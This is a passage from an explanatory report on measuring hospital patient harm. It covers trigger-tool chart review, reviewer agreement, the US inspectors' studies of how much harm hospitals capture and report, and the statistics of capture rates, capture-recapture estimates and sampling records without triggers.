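Reviewers agree most on triggers they can read as a number. The Health Quality & Safety Commission reports a study by Naessens and colleagues in which agreement between nurses had a kappa of 0.9 for a blood clotting result above a set limit, but only 0.11 for signs that a patient had received too much sedative. A nurse has to infer oversedation from notes that may record only that the patient was sleepy.

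The most common disagreement seems to be about whether a harm event occurred at all. In a study also covered by the New Zealand review, Schildmeijer and colleagues had five Swedish hospital teams review the same 50 records. Of the events that at least one team found, only 7 percent were found by all five. The teams disagreed partly because they had different ideas of what counts as harm.

Once reviewers accept that an event happened, they agree fairly well about its details. When the Dutch team repeated its review after a year, it reached kappas of 0.67 to 0.93 on the cause, severity and preventability of the events it found both times. Counting only those events probably makes judgements about cause look easier than they are. If a patient becomes confused after surgery, one reviewer may blame a new sleeping tablet and another an infection. The second reviewer does not record a harm event,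 so their disagreement about cause is counted as a disagreement about whether there was any harm.

Severity ratings matter less for counting events than for tracking serious harm separately, since an event counts whether reviewers put it in category E or F. Serious events are few, so moving two or three to another category could change their rate a lot.

### Harm that staff never wrote down

Record review can find only harm that left evidence in the record. The Health Quality & Safety Commission notes that this depends on clinicians noticing what happens to a patient and being willing to write it down. Records also contain little about harm that appears after discharge, unless the patient comes back. Bad handwriting is another problem, and caused most of the disagreements in the ambulance study. Classen and colleagues accept that their count is a minimum, and note that researchers who watch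 care directly find more harm than those who read records.

Defenders of the tool can reply that antidotes and laboratory results enter the record even if nobody admits a mistake. This argument works well for bleeding or an opioid overdose, but less well for a patient who was in pain all night, or who became confused and recovered before anyone wrote it down. Hospitals may need other methods to find such harm. The New Zealand review cites work at a British hospital where seven methods of finding harm overlapped very little in what they found.

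Poor records also make trends harder to read. Suppose care causes 40 harm events per 100 admissions, but the notes are so thin that reviewers can find only half of them, giving a measured rate of 20. The hospital then installs an electronic record that lets reviewers find three-quarters of the events, and in the same year safer care reduces the true rate to 32. Managers see the measured rate rise by a fifth, to 24, although harm has fallen by a fifth.

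A hospital can reduce the risk of mistaking fuller notes for more harm by marking the date of a new record system on its run chart and starting a new series from there. It can also check whether events found through laboratory results rose as much as events found through written notes. If only the events found through notes rose, better notes are the likely reason, although doctors can also change how often they order tests. Reading records in random order does not solve this problem. If the North Carolina hospitals kept fuller notes in 2007 than in 2002, the flat trend could hide a real improvement.

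### The cost of the time limit

The 20-minute limit on each record probably causes reviewers to miss the most harm in the records of long hospital stays, which they are least likely to finish and which are more likely to contain harm. In the study by Classen and colleagues, patients with a harm event stayed 7.7 days on average, and the others 3.5 days.

Reviewers sometimes need more than 20 minutes per file. In *Estimating the Frequency of Inpatient Adverse Events Using a 2-Step Retrospective Chart Review*, reviewers tried two tools on separate samples of 100 patients. With the first, they spent a median of 19 minutes on a file and found one harm event. With the second, they spent a median of 29 minutes and found 30 events, and a quarter of the files took 57 minutes or more. The extra time cannot explain most of this difference, because reviewers also found more than twice as many triggers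 with the second tool. But a 20-minute limit would have cut short many of the reviews done with that tool.

The best evidence for the time limit comes from hospital A, where the trigger tool identified nearly all the patients in whom a far more thorough reading found harm. Reviewers could still have missed events, since one who finds one event and runs out of time before the next two has still identified the patient. A hospital that only wants to follow its own rate of harm can tolerate these misses as long as records stay about the same length. If a new computer system doubles the number of pages, reviewers will get through less of each record, and the measured rate may fall for that reason alone.

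### Trends within a hospital and rankings between hospitals

The tool is most reliable when the same people use it in the same hospital for years. Rutberg, Borgstedt Risberg and colleagues (2014), in *Characterisations of adverse events detected in a university hospital*, describe a 650-bed Swedish hospital that reviewed 20 records a month from 2009 to 2012. The hospital also compared the results with its incident reports. According to the New Zealand review, staff had reported only 6.3 percent of the events that reviewers found.

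Keeping the same reviewers matters a great deal. The Health Quality & Safety Commission describes a Danish test in which Mattsson and colleagues had two teams review the same 240 records from one hospital. The teams' agreement had a kappa of 0.45, and their charts of harm over time led to different conclusions. A hospital that replaced its reviewers halfway through could therefore see a trend that is not there, or miss a real one. Before a reviewer leaves, it would make sense for the old and new reviewers to both review several of the same batches, so that the hospital can measure the difference between them.

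Even with the same reviewers, a small change in the number of events found is weak evidence of a real change in harm. A hospital that reads 240 records a year and finds about 96 events would need a difference of roughly 28 percent between two years to rule out chance at the usual 95 percent confidence level. With more years of data, it can detect smaller changes if they continue in the same direction.

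Ranking hospitals by their harm rates is much harder to defend. Eggenschwiler and colleagues combined 54 studies with 194,470 admissions and found an average of 30 harm events per 100 admissions. But the rates varied so much that the underlying rate in a new study of a similar setting could be anywhere from 5 to 165. Patients' age, the type of hospital and the quality of the studies explained some of the variation. The rest is hard to explain because many studies did not report whether they counted harm from before admission or after discharge.

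Whether a hospital counts harm that began before admission can change its rate substantially. Kennerly and colleagues found that 40 percent of harm events were already present on admission, while Griffin and Resar's figure was under 10 percent. At the higher share, a hospital with 40 events per 100 admissions would report only 24 if it left out harm that began elsewhere.

Reviewers alone can produce an even larger difference. The five Swedish teams that read the same 50 records found rates from 27 to 99 events per 1,000 patient days. If each team had been reporting on its own hospital, one hospital would have seemed nearly four times as dangerous as another. The Health Quality & Safety Commission considers comparisons between hospitals "highly problematic" when different teams do the reviews.

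To get comparable figures, a regulator could have one team review every hospital's records, as Classen and colleagues' team did at three hospitals. The rates there ranged only from 43 to 56 events per 100 admissions, and differences between the patients could still account for that gap. But outside reviewers don't know a hospital's records as well as its own staff do, and in North Carolina they found less of the harm and agreed with each other less often. The regulator may therefore have to accept that its reviewers will miss more harm than hospital staff would.

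## How US inspectors measured what hospitals failed to report

Inspectors at the US health department have twice estimated how much patient harm hospitals know about, without ranking any hospital. They drew a national sample of patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme that mainly covers people aged 65 and over. Nurses and physicians searched the patients' records for harm. The inspectors then wrote to each hospital where a patient had been harmed, described the event, and asked whether the hospital's own systems had recorded it.

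Hospitals had to account for fewer than two events each on average, far too few to judge a single hospital, but the hospitals' combined answers give a national capture rate. Like any such rate, it leaves out events that both the staff and the reviewers missed.

Congress prompted this work in 2006 by ordering the department's Office of Inspector General (OIG) to report on "never events", a short list of disasters such as surgery on the wrong patient. After consulting congressional staff, the office widened the study to all harm from care. The first national study, HHS OIG's *Adverse Events in Hospitals* (2010), found that only 0.6 percent of patients had suffered an event on the list, but 27 percent had been harmed in some way.

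### Finding the harm

Hospitals discharged nearly a million Medicare patients in October 2008. The office picked 785 of them at random and dropped five whose hospitals it was already investigating. The remaining 780 patients had 838 hospital stays.

In the first stage of the review, a case went on to a physician for any of these reasons:

- A nurse using a modified Global Trigger Tool found signs of harm.
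- A medical coder found a diagnosis in the billing data that the hospital had marked as absent on admission.
- The patient was back in hospital within 30 days.

The first stage sent 420 cases to physicians, who read the full records and found 302 harm events. The count excludes harm in records that the first stage did not flag.

The office uses "adverse event" more narrowly than Griffin and Resar do, to mean harm in categories F to I, which range from a prolonged hospital stay to death. It also counts as adverse events anything on the list of never events or on Medicare's list of hospital-acquired conditions, for which Medicare no longer pays hospitals extra. It calls the milder harm in category E a "temporary harm event". Unlike Griffin and Resar, it includes harm from care that staff failed to give, such as untreated constipation.

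In the 2010 study, 13.5 percent of patients had at least one adverse event, and another 13.5 percent had only temporary harm. Temporary harm was not always minor. Some events were classed as temporary only because a more serious illness kept the patient in hospital long enough for staff to treat the harm before discharge.

The physicians judged 44 percent of all events preventable. HHS OIG estimated that harm from care contributed to the deaths of 15,000 Medicare patients nationwide that month. The estimate is based on about a dozen deaths in the sample, and a 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 9,000 to 27,000.

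### Forty events out of 293

For its 2012 report on incident reporting, the HHS Office of Inspector General contacted the 195 hospitals where the 302 events happened. Responses from 189 hospitals covered 293 of the events. The office obtained documents for every event that a hospital said it had captured.

Hospitals had captured 40 of the 293 events, or 14 percent, with a 95 percent interval of 10 to 18 percent. Departments had recorded 11 of the 40 in their own systems, such as infection logs, and the hospital's safety staff often learned of these only from periodic summaries. In one hospital, a nurse entered a pressure ulcer in a log of skin wounds, and the safety staff saw it at the end of the month.

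The true capture rate may be somewhat higher. The office asked its questions two years after the events, and some hospitals may no longer have had the reports or may have withheld them for fear of liability.

Capture depended heavily on the type of harm:

| Type of harm | Events | Captured |
|---|---|---|
| Fall with injury | 5 | 5 |
| Delirium or other mental change linked to medication | 29 | 7 |
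| Pressure ulcer | 22 | 5 |
| Bleeding linked to medication | 15 | 2 |
| Low blood sugar linked to medication | 17 | 2 |
| Too much intravenous fluid | 24 | 0 |

Hospitals train staff to report falls, which happen at a particular moment, whereas fluid overload can build up gradually without any one moment that looks like an incident. The numbers in each row are small, but five out of five and none out of 24 would be very unlikely if the reporting rates were the same.

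The HHS Office of Inspector General found no sign that hospital staff reported serious harm more reliably than minor harm. Hospitals had captured 13 percent of adverse events and 14 percent of temporary harm events. They had captured only two of the 18 events that caused permanent disability or death. The 16 they missed included four cases in which patients on blood thinners bled to death.

### Why staff did not report

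The office also asked the hospitals why the other 253 events were missing. For 61 percent of all the events, administrators thought staff had not seen anything reportable. For another 25 percent, they said staff usually report that type of harm but had not done so this time.

The administrators gave these reasons why staff might have seen nothing to report:

| Reason | Share of all 293 events |
|---|---|
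| Nobody could see an error | 12% |
| The harm was an expected outcome or side effect | 12% |
| It did little harm, or staff put it right | 11% |
| It was not on the hospital's list of mandatory reports | 9% |
| It happens often in hospitals | 8% |
| Symptoms appeared after discharge | 5% |
| The patient had a history of similar events | 4% |
| No reason given | 2% |

If staff had reported every event of the types they usually report, the capture rate would have risen from 14 to 38 percent, and most of the harm would still have gone unreported. Hospitals would therefore have gained much more by changing what staff thought they were supposed to report than by urging them to be more diligent.

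These explanations are second-hand, though, because administrators were guessing what their colleagues had thought two years earlier. It is also more comfortable to say that staff did not see an event as reportable than to say that they saw it and kept quiet. When staff did not report a kind of event they usually report, administrators suspected that they were short of time or assumed a colleague would file the report.

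The reporting rules were vague. Administrators at the 34 hospitals that had captured at least one event told the office they wanted staff to report any harm, but none of these hospitals had a list of events that staff had to report. Relias Media's *The OIG on incident reporting*, a trade commentary, argued that the 14 percent figure was not evidence of neglect or a cover-up, because federal rules told hospitals to track harm without saying what to track.

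Vague reporting rules cannot fully explain why harm went unreported. In the sample, hospitals had captured none of the five never events and only one of the eight Medicare hospital-acquired conditions, although clinicians widely recognise both categories as harm.

### What hospitals did with the reports

Nurses had filed 31 of the 40 reports. In 24 cases a nurse had noticed the harm while caring for the patient. Hospitals found the other 16 events through checks such as skin assessments and reviews of blood cultures. One hospital found an event by reviewing a patient's medication after staff gave an emergency rescue drug, in effect using the drug as a trigger.

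Hospitals investigated 28 of the 40 events. They did not investigate the other 12 because they thought these were isolated and unlikely to happen again. Five of the 40 reports led to a change in policy or practice, three of them as part of a review of many similar events. For most of the rest, hospitals had concluded that nothing was wrong with their systems. For example, some patients develop pressure ulcers even on special mattresses and with regular turning.

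### The same questions ten years later

The office repeated the record review for patients discharged in October 2018. HHS OIG's *Adverse Events in Hospitals* (2022) reports that 25 percent of the 770 patients were harmed; 12 percent had an adverse event and 13 percent had only temporary harm. Medication was linked to 43 percent of the events. Physicians again judged 43 percent of events preventable. The harm rate would have been 13 percent if the office had counted only preventable events.

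In *Adverse Events* (2025), an overview of its work, HHS OIG warns that the two harm rates can't be compared directly because its method and the Medicare population changed. The difference between the rates therefore doesn't show that hospitals became slightly safer.

The reviewers had found 299 harm events at 179 hospitals. For *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (2025), HHS OIG asked the hospitals about these events. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, 154 hospitals answered in 2023, covering 266 events.

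| | Discharged October 2008 | Discharged October 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients sampled | 780 | 770 |
| Harm events found | 302 | 299 |
| Events that hospitals answered about | 293 | 266 |
| Captured | 40 (14%) | 94 (35%) |
| Not captured | 253 (86%) | about 130 (49%) |
| Unclear | no such group | about 42 (16%) |

TechTarget's *Half of patient safety events, patient harms go unreported* breaks down the reasons hospitals missed these events. In 46 percent of the missed events, staff did not consider the event to be harm. In 20 percent they could not tell it apart from the patient's underlying disease, and in 16 percent capturing such events was not standard practice (Fierce Healthcare gives 18 percent). Another 4 percent appeared after discharge. Hospitals admitted in only 8 percent of cases that their systems should have caught the event.

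As in 2012, hospitals were no more likely to capture severe harm than temporary harm. They missed more of the harm from surgery and other procedures. Teaching hospitals missed more than other hospitals, and the office suggested this might be because their care is more complex.

Hospitals often did not investigate the events they captured. The office had enough information about 48 of the 94 captured events to tell what happened next. Hospitals had investigated 17 of these, or 35 percent, compared with 70 percent in 2012. Eleven of the investigations led to improvements such as staff training or closer monitoring. TechTarget compares the 17 with all 94 captured events, which makes the share look like 18 percent. Hospitals that did not investigate an event often gave the same reasons as those that had missed one, for example that the harm was a known risk of the treatment.

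### Why 86 percent and 49 percent do not compare

The share of harm that hospitals missed seems to have fallen from 86 percent to 49 percent. TechTarget takes this as a sign that hospitals' systems had improved, while HHS OIG says more cautiously that hospitals "may have improved".

Part of the difference comes from the unclear answers. The 2012 study classed every event as captured or not captured, while the later study classed 16 percent as neither. The later capture rate would be 35 percent if hospitals had missed all the unclear events and 51 percent if they had captured them all. A comparison should therefore set the 2012 study's rate of 14 percent against that range.

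The delay may explain some of the uncertainty. Hospitals had to answer in 2023 about patients who had gone home in 2018, while the gap in the earlier study was two years. They also answered about a smaller share of events, 89 percent compared with 97 percent.

Even 35 percent is too far above 14 percent for chance to explain the difference, but the later study used a broader measure. In 2012 the office asked about incident reporting systems. In the later study it asked about "incident reporting or other surveillance systems", so an event could count as captured even if nobody had filed a report.

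Fierce Healthcare reports that medical record reviews flagged 54 percent of the captured events and real-time patient monitoring 40 percent. If no event falls into both groups, only about six of the 94 were found another way, such as by a nurse deciding to file a report, or 2 percent of all 266 events. The share of staff reports could be larger, because a nurse who finds harm while checking records may then report it, as happened in 2012. But these figures don't show that staff had become more willing to report.

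The earlier count also went beyond staff reports, since it included the 11 events from departmental systems. Without them, the capture rate would have been 10 percent. HHS OIG's *Adverse Events in Hospitals* (2022) describes the 2012 figure as covering incident reports and "other internal surveillance systems". Because the two definitions of capture overlap, it is hard to say how much of the increase comes from the wider definition.

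Measured against what hospitals expected to catch, their capture rate rose sharply between the two studies. In 2012 they had captured 40 events and missed about 72 of types that their staff usually report, a rate of 36 percent. In the later study they had captured 94 and said that their systems should have caught about ten more, a rate of 90 percent. Hospitals may have become much better at finding the harm they look for. They may also have become more willing to say that they were never looking for the rest, and the unclear answers could hide more failures.

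### What reached outside bodies

HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025) checked the 94 captured events against federal and state reporting rules to see whether hospitals had also reported them externally. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, requires hospitals to report certain infections to a national database. In October 2018, 26 states and the District of Columbia also required hospitals to report some kinds of harm, usually the most serious.

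Under these rules, hospitals should have reported 15 of the 94 events, but they reported five. They sent four of the nine reportable infections to the national database and one of the eight events that states required to a state. Two of the 15 events fell under both sets of rules. Hospitals also voluntarily reported seven of the other 79 events.

Two of the events that hospitals failed to report to a state contributed to a patient's death. In one, a patient with dying intestinal tissue waited five days for surgery. When the office asked about it, the hospital could not confirm whether it had reported the death. The office counted such answers as failures to report, so the true number of reports may be slightly higher than five.

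Some hospitals had misunderstood the rules. One did not report a bowel infection because it believed the patient had arrived with it, but the office's physicians found that the infection had developed more than three days after admission.

In the office's earlier study of state reporting, hospitals' own systems missed nearly all the reportable events. The office later found that even when those systems captured an event, hospitals usually didn't report it to outside bodies. Because the office checked only captured events, outside bodies probably heard of less than a third of the harm they should have.

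### Whether a known side effect is harm

All these capture rates depend on a count of harm that some clinicians reject. *Are 25 Percent of Hospital Patients Really Harmed?*, an opinion piece in RACmonitor, gives the example of a patient who could not swallow after a stroke. Staff fed the patient through a tube, which was the right treatment, but material got into the lungs and caused pneumonia. The office counted this as harm. The piece objects that even perfect care has side effects and that most of the harm the office found was an expected side effect of this kind.

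HHS OIG's defence is that people stop noticing harm when it is common. Its *Adverse Events Toolkit*, a guide to record review, says clinicians often do not acknowledge harm because it is "so routine". The office also shares Griffin and Resar's reason for counting harm from every cause.

Staff in the later study often agreed with RACmonitor, since they did not consider 46 percent of the missed events to be harm. Excluding those roughly 60 events would raise the capture rate from 35 to about 46 percent, or to 66 percent if hospitals had captured all the unclear ones. Much of the gap therefore comes from disagreement about definitions, but the hospitals' systems also missed many events that their own staff considered harm.

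The office's figures also give some support to its argument about routine harm. Physicians judged 43 percent of the events in the 2018 sample preventable. If staff treat a type of injury as a normal part of care, they are unlikely to notice which cases better care would have prevented.

### Learning from reports or counting harm

Another way to defend hospitals is to accept the count of harm but deny that a low capture rate is a failure. On this view, incident reports exist to help hospitals learn from what went wrong, not to measure how often it happens. A few good accounts from the nurses who were there may be enough to work out why a hospital's patients get pressure ulcers, without a report on every one.

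The administrators whom the HHS Office of Inspector General interviewed for the 2012 report gave this view some support. They knew that reports were an incomplete guide to how often harm occurs, and used them mainly because staff who were present could describe the patient, the circumstances and what had gone wrong in more detail than other methods provide. The office noted that reporting habits vary so much that rates of harm are hard to estimate from the number of reports.

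Hospitals also used incident reports to find out what harm they were causing. Federal rules require them to "measure, analyze, and track" harm, and incident reports were a common way to comply. All 34 administrators said they relied on the reports for much of the information behind their safety work. The private bodies that accredit most hospitals did not normally check how a hospital collected information about harmful events unless something else had gone wrong. So a hospital could meet the requirement with a system that missed most harm, and probably nobody would notice.

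Donald Berwick, who then ran CMS, agreed with the office on this point. In November 2011, commenting on a draft of the 2012 report, he called the ability to identify harm "an essential component" of hospitals' efforts to prevent more of it.

An unrepresentative sample of reports is a problem even for a hospital that only wants to learn from them. Twenty-two of the 34 administrators said that underreporting distorts the measurement of harm. They worried that it could draw resources towards falls, which are easy to notice, and away from complications such as blood clots, which develop more slowly. The 2012 sample supports their concern, since the reports covered every fall but none of the patients who received too much fluid.

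The reports were not always useful for learning, either. Of the 19 complete report forms the office received, nearly all gave the date, the place and a description of the event, but only ten listed contributing factors and only six indicated whether the event was preventable. Several administrators considered the contributing factors the most useful part of a report.

HHS OIG accepts that hospitals cannot capture every harm event, but it attributes some of the misses to narrow definitions, according to a quotation in the trade publication BenefitsPRO (2025). In 2012 the office asked CMS and the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality to draw up a list of events that hospitals could use to teach staff what to report. In 2025 it asked the same two agencies to agree on common definitions of harm. It also recommended that CMS make hospital inspectors prioritize the rule on tracking harm. CMS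 neither accepted nor rejected that recommendation, and the office closed it in November 2025 without any action having been taken. HHS OIG lists the other recommendations from its 2025 report as still open.

Common definitions would make it clearer what to report, but staff would still have to notice the harm and find time to report it. Hospitals can learn from what staff write in incident reports and also review patient records to look for harm that nobody reported. By 2012, 18 of the 34 administrators were already combining incident reports with record reviews.

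## How to calculate underreporting and the events both methods miss

A hospital with incident reports and record reviews for the same patients can estimate how much harm its staff leave unreported. The basic calculation is a single division:

capture rate = events found by reviewers that are also in the register ÷ all events found by reviewers

Suppose reviewers find 200 harm events, and staff had reported 30 of them. The capture rate is 30 ÷ 200, or 15 percent. The federal inspectors' 14 percent is also a capture rate.

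### The margin of error

If p is the capture rate and n is the number of events the reviewers found, the usual 95 percent interval is:

p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Here the margin is 1.96 × √(0.15 × 0.85 ÷ 200), or about 5 percentage points, so the interval runs from 10 to 20 percent. The formula fails when staff reported very few of the events. In Regina, where staff reported two of 36 overdoses, it would give −2 to 13 percent instead of the exact interval of 1 to 19 percent.

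The formula also treats the 200 events as if staff reported or missed each one independently, but one patient may suffer several events. *Sensitivity of routine system for reporting patient safety incidents*, by Sari, Sheldon and colleagues, compared record review with staff reports at a large English hospital and counted 324 incidents in 230 admissions. A nurse who reports a patient's fall may well add the patient's pressure ulcer to the form, and if nobody files a form, both go unreported.

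Suppose the 200 events happened to 100 patients, two each, and staff always reported both or neither. The hospital then has only 100 independent observations, and the interval widens to 8 to 22 percent. In general, the variance of the estimate grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of events per patient and r is the correlation, from 0 to 1, in whether events from the same patient are reported. Clustering by ward also increases the variance if some wards report a larger share of their events than others.

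Sampling weights usually widen the interval too. Suppose reviewers read every intensive care record but only one in nine of the others, and find 100 events in each group. Staff had reported 20 of the intensive care events and 10 of the others. Each event from outside intensive care represents nine, so the weighted capture rate is (20 + 9 × 10) ÷ (100 + 9 × 100), or 11 percent. This estimate depends almost entirely on the 100 events from outside intensive care, so its margin of error is 5.3 points, compared with 4.3 points for 200 equally weighted events.

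### Two lists and the events on neither

Capture-recapture is a way to estimate how many events both the staff and the reviewers missed. Biologists developed it to count animals. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then check what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose the register contains 50 harm events for the patients in the example, and reviewers found 30 of these. The register therefore contains 15 percent of the events the reviewers found. If it also contains 15 percent of the events they missed, the 50 reports make up 15 percent of all events. This gives the Lincoln-Petersen estimator:

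total events = found by reviewers × in the register ÷ on both lists = 200 × 50 ÷ 30 = 333

The two lists together contain 220 different events, so about 113 are on neither.

This estimator tends to be too high when the lists share few events, and it cannot be calculated at all when they share none. The Chapman estimator adds one to each count to reduce the problem:

total events = (201 × 51 ÷ 31) − 1 = 330

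The 95 percent interval runs from about 260 to 400. It covers only chance, and the method has to meet several other conditions. *Drug-Induced Acute Kidney Injury*, a French study that applied capture-recapture to hospital data, checked six:

- All the cases are real, and both lists define a case in the same way.
- Cases do not differ in how likely they are to get onto a list.
- Nobody enters or leaves the population during the study.
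- The lists cover the same period and the same place.
- Researchers identify every case that appears on both lists.
- The lists are independent, so being on one does not make a case more or less likely to be on the other.

Clerical errors can inflate the estimate. If wrong dates on the forms hid six of the 30 matches, it would rise from 333 to 417.

### When the capture rate is not the register's sensitivity

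Hospitals want to know the register's sensitivity, which is the share of all harm events that it contains. The capture rate equals the sensitivity only if the two lists are independent. If well-documented events are both easier for reviewers to find and more likely to be reported, the capture rate is higher than the sensitivity.

The counts in the example could have come from a hospital with 500 harm events:

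| | Well documented | Poorly documented | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm events | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Found by reviewers | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| Reported by staff | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Found and reported | 24 | 6 | 30 |

Within each column, the lists are independent. For example, staff reported 30 percent of all the well-documented events and 30 percent of those the reviewers found. But the reviewers' 200 events include far too many well-documented ones. The register's sensitivity is 50 ÷ 500, or 10 percent, while the capture rate is 15 percent. They are related as follows:

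capture rate = register's sensitivity × (share of reported events that reviewers find ÷ share of all events that reviewers find)

In the table, this is 10 percent × (60 ÷ 40). The same dependence makes the Lincoln-Petersen estimate too low, at 333 events instead of 500.

Lists can also depend on each other because people tell each other about events. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country*, a study of workplace deaths in Norway, notes that when the police and labour inspectors hear of a death, the doctor who examines the body probably hears of it too and records it as work-related. In a hospital, a nurse who files an incident report may also write a fuller note in the chart. If staff report events but leave them out of the chart, the calculated capture rate will be too low.

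Nobody can tell from two lists alone whether they are independent. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, a review of such studies, therefore recommends using at least three lists. Researchers can also merge lists that clearly depend on each other. *Capture-recapture analysis of all-cause mortality data in Bohol, Philippines* combined two official lists of deaths and compared the result with church records.

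These problems affect studies that use capture-recapture to judge a reporting system. According to *Use of the Capture-Recapture Method*, the French database of reported drug reactions included 6.1 percent of drug-induced kidney injuries, while the researchers' own group of patients included 75 percent. If the injuries the researchers found were also the ones doctors were most likely to report, both percentages are too high.

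### Drug injuries found by computer, chart review and staff

A study that compiled three lists of drug injuries shows how far such an estimate can be trusted. In *Identifying Adverse Drug Events* (1998), Jha, Kuperman and colleagues looked for these injuries among all patients admitted to nine units of one hospital over eight months. A computer program much like the one at LDS Hospital raised alerts, and a trained reviewer checked the patient's record. Other reviewers read charts intensively without knowing what the program had found. The researchers also prompted nurses and pharmacists to report injuries.

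| Method | Drug injuries found | Staff hours per week |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alerts | 275 | 11 |
| Chart review | 398 | 55 |
| Prompted staff reports | 23 | 5 |
| At least one method | 617 | |

The computer alerts found 275 injuries and chart review found 398, but the alerts found about three and a half times as many per hour of work. Only 76 injuries were on both lists. The Lincoln-Petersen estimate of the total is 275 × 398 ÷ 76, or about 1,440 injuries. The Chapman estimate is 1,429, with an interval from about 1,190 to 1,670. Together the two methods found 597 injuries, so by either estimate they missed more than 800.

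The share of injuries that staff reported depends on the denominator. Jha and colleagues give 4 percent, which is 23 of the 617 injuries found by any method. Dividing by the estimated total of 1,440 instead gives 1.6 percent. The counts also imply that staff reported only three of the 597 injuries that the other two methods found, a capture rate of 0.5 percent.

However, the estimate of 1,440 assumes that the computer and the chart reviewers did not tend to find different kinds of injury. Gandhi and Bates, in *Computer Adverse Drug Event (ADE) Detection and Alerts*, explain that such programs mostly search for particular drugs and abnormal laboratory values. A person reading the chart can also find a nurse's note that the patient was confused. In Jha and colleagues' study, 51 percent of the injuries the computer found were severe, compared with 42 percent of those found by chart review.

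Suppose there were 1,000 injuries. Half left a clear trace in the laboratory results, and the other half appeared only in the notes. The computer finds 50 percent of the first group and 5 percent of the second. Chart reviewers find 25 percent of the first and 55 percent of the second.

| | In laboratory results | Only in notes | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug injuries | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Found by computer | 250 | 25 | 275 |
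| Found by chart reviewers | 125 | 275 | 400 |
| Found by both | 62 | 14 | 76 |

These counts are almost identical to the real ones and would also give an estimate of about 1,440, nearly 50% more than the true total. If researchers could sort the injuries into the two kinds and estimate each separately, they would correctly get about 500 for each. But they have to know which differences matter, and some groups may then be too small for a useful estimate.

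The staff reports provide a partial check. If there were 1,440 injuries and the three methods were independent, the computer and the chart reviewers should have found 41 percent of the 23 injuries that staff reported, or nine or ten. Chance would produce three or fewer only about three times in a thousand, so the simple model does not fit. Staff may have noticed yet another kind of injury, or the total may be much higher than 1,440.

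Tinoco, Evans and colleagues found an even smaller overlap when they compared computer surveillance with chart review. Of the drug injuries that at least one method found, the computer found 52 percent and reviewers found 51 percent, but only 3 percent were found by both. The Lincoln-Petersen estimate would be about nine times the number found. For infections, the overlap was 26 percent, and the same calculation gives only 1.2 times the number found. The figure for drug injuries is hard to believe as an estimate of hidden harm because, as the researchers explain, the computer missed events that had no coded information. It therefore had little chance of detecting many of the injuries that reviewers found.

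The types of event on an incident register can cause the same trouble. Sari and colleagues compared the two methods in 1,006 admissions from 2004, and counted incidents that could have caused harm as well as those that did. Reviewers found 303 incidents, the register contained 54, and 33 were on both lists. The overall capture rate was 11 percent, but it varied widely by type:

| Type of incident | Found by reviewers | Also in the register |
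|---|---|---|
| Fall | 48 | 25 |
| Drug problem | 19 | 2 |
| Pressure ulcer | 13 | 3 |
| Infection | 44 | 0 |
| Unplanned readmission | 85 | 0 |

For all incidents together, the Lincoln-Petersen estimate is 496. Reviewers found 33 of the 54 incidents in the register, or 61 percent, and the estimate assumes that they also found 61 percent of the readmissions and infections. The register contained no incidents of those types, so it can't show how many of them the reviewers missed. For the types that staff were always expected to report, the estimate is 193, compared with 139 found. The hospital could reasonably use the estimate of 193, with some caution, but should not make one for the other types.

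### Events in records without triggers

As at Duke, reviewers who read only the triggered records cannot tell how much harm the triggers missed. If they assume that every record without a trigger is free of harm, the triggers will seem to have found all of it. This is called verification bias, because the result of the first test determines which records reviewers check.

*Using computerized data to identify adverse drug events in outpatients* (Honigman, Lee and colleagues, 2001) searched a year of electronic records for possible drug injuries. The search flagged 25,056 incidents, which the researchers estimated to contain 864 injuries, with an interval of 750 to 978. That interval does not account for injuries the search failed to flag.

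Positive predictive value can rise even when the computer misses more injuries, because stricter rules may remove true alerts along with false ones. Jha and colleagues changed their computer's rules during the study and raised the value from 16 to 23 percent. A hospital that tightens its rules needs to check some of the records that no longer raise an alert.

To estimate all the events, reviewers can read a random sample of trigger-negative records as thoroughly as the others. They then add the two groups together:

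records with an event = triggered records × share with an event + trigger-negative records × share with an event

Statisticians call this a stratified estimator. Suppose a hospital has 10,000 records, and 1,000 of them contain a trigger. Reviewers read all 1,000 and find an event in 200. They also read 300 of the other 9,000 records and find an event in six, or 2 percent:

1,000 × 0.20 + 9,000 × 0.02 = 200 + 180 = 380

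The triggers led to 200 of the estimated 380 records with harm, a sensitivity of 53 percent. But each event found in the small sample represents 30 in the hospital, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from the six events found there. The 95 percent interval for the total runs from about 270 to 590, which puts the triggers' sensitivity between 34 and 75 percent. The hospital would learn more from reading more trigger-negative records than from refining its review of the triggered ones.

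Researchers can divide records into more than two groups. *Adverse Drug Events in Ambulatory Care* (2024) used 994 diagnosis codes to group outpatient records by how likely they were to mention drug harm, then sampled notes at random within each group. This lets reviewers concentrate on the likely records while still giving the others a chance of selection.

In the study by Sari and colleagues, nurses found at least one warning sign in 448 of the 1,006 records. Doctors read all 448, as well as 112 of the 558 records without a sign. Each incident in those 112 records would represent about five among the 558, but the published total of 324 incidents was not adjusted for this.

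### What a sample with no events can prove

Reviewers may find no events at all in their sample of trigger-negative records. This does not show that the rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the probability of finding nothing in n records is (1 − p) to the power n. Setting this to 5 percent and solving for p gives approximately:

highest plausible rate = 3 ÷ n

By the rule of three, if reviewers find no events in a sample of n records, the 95 percent upper limit on the event rate is about 3/n. If the 300 sampled trigger-negative records had contained no events, the rate among all 9,000 could still be as high as 1 percent, or 90 records. The triggers would then have led reviewers to only 200 of 290 records with an event, or 69 percent. To lower the limit to 0.1 percent, reviewers would have to find no events in about 3,000 records. Sample size matters even more for AI transcripts, where the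 trigger-negative group may contain millions of runs.

For very small samples, an exact calculation is better than the rule of three. In Sari and colleagues' study, reviewers found all six admissions with harm that appeared in the register. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 50 percent for the share of such admissions that reviewers miss, and the exact calculation gives 39 percent. Both limits are far too high to show that reviewers miss no harm.

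The rule also assumes that reviewers recognise every event in the records they read. If they recognise only half, the limit doubles to 6 ÷ n.

### Correcting for reviewers' mistakes

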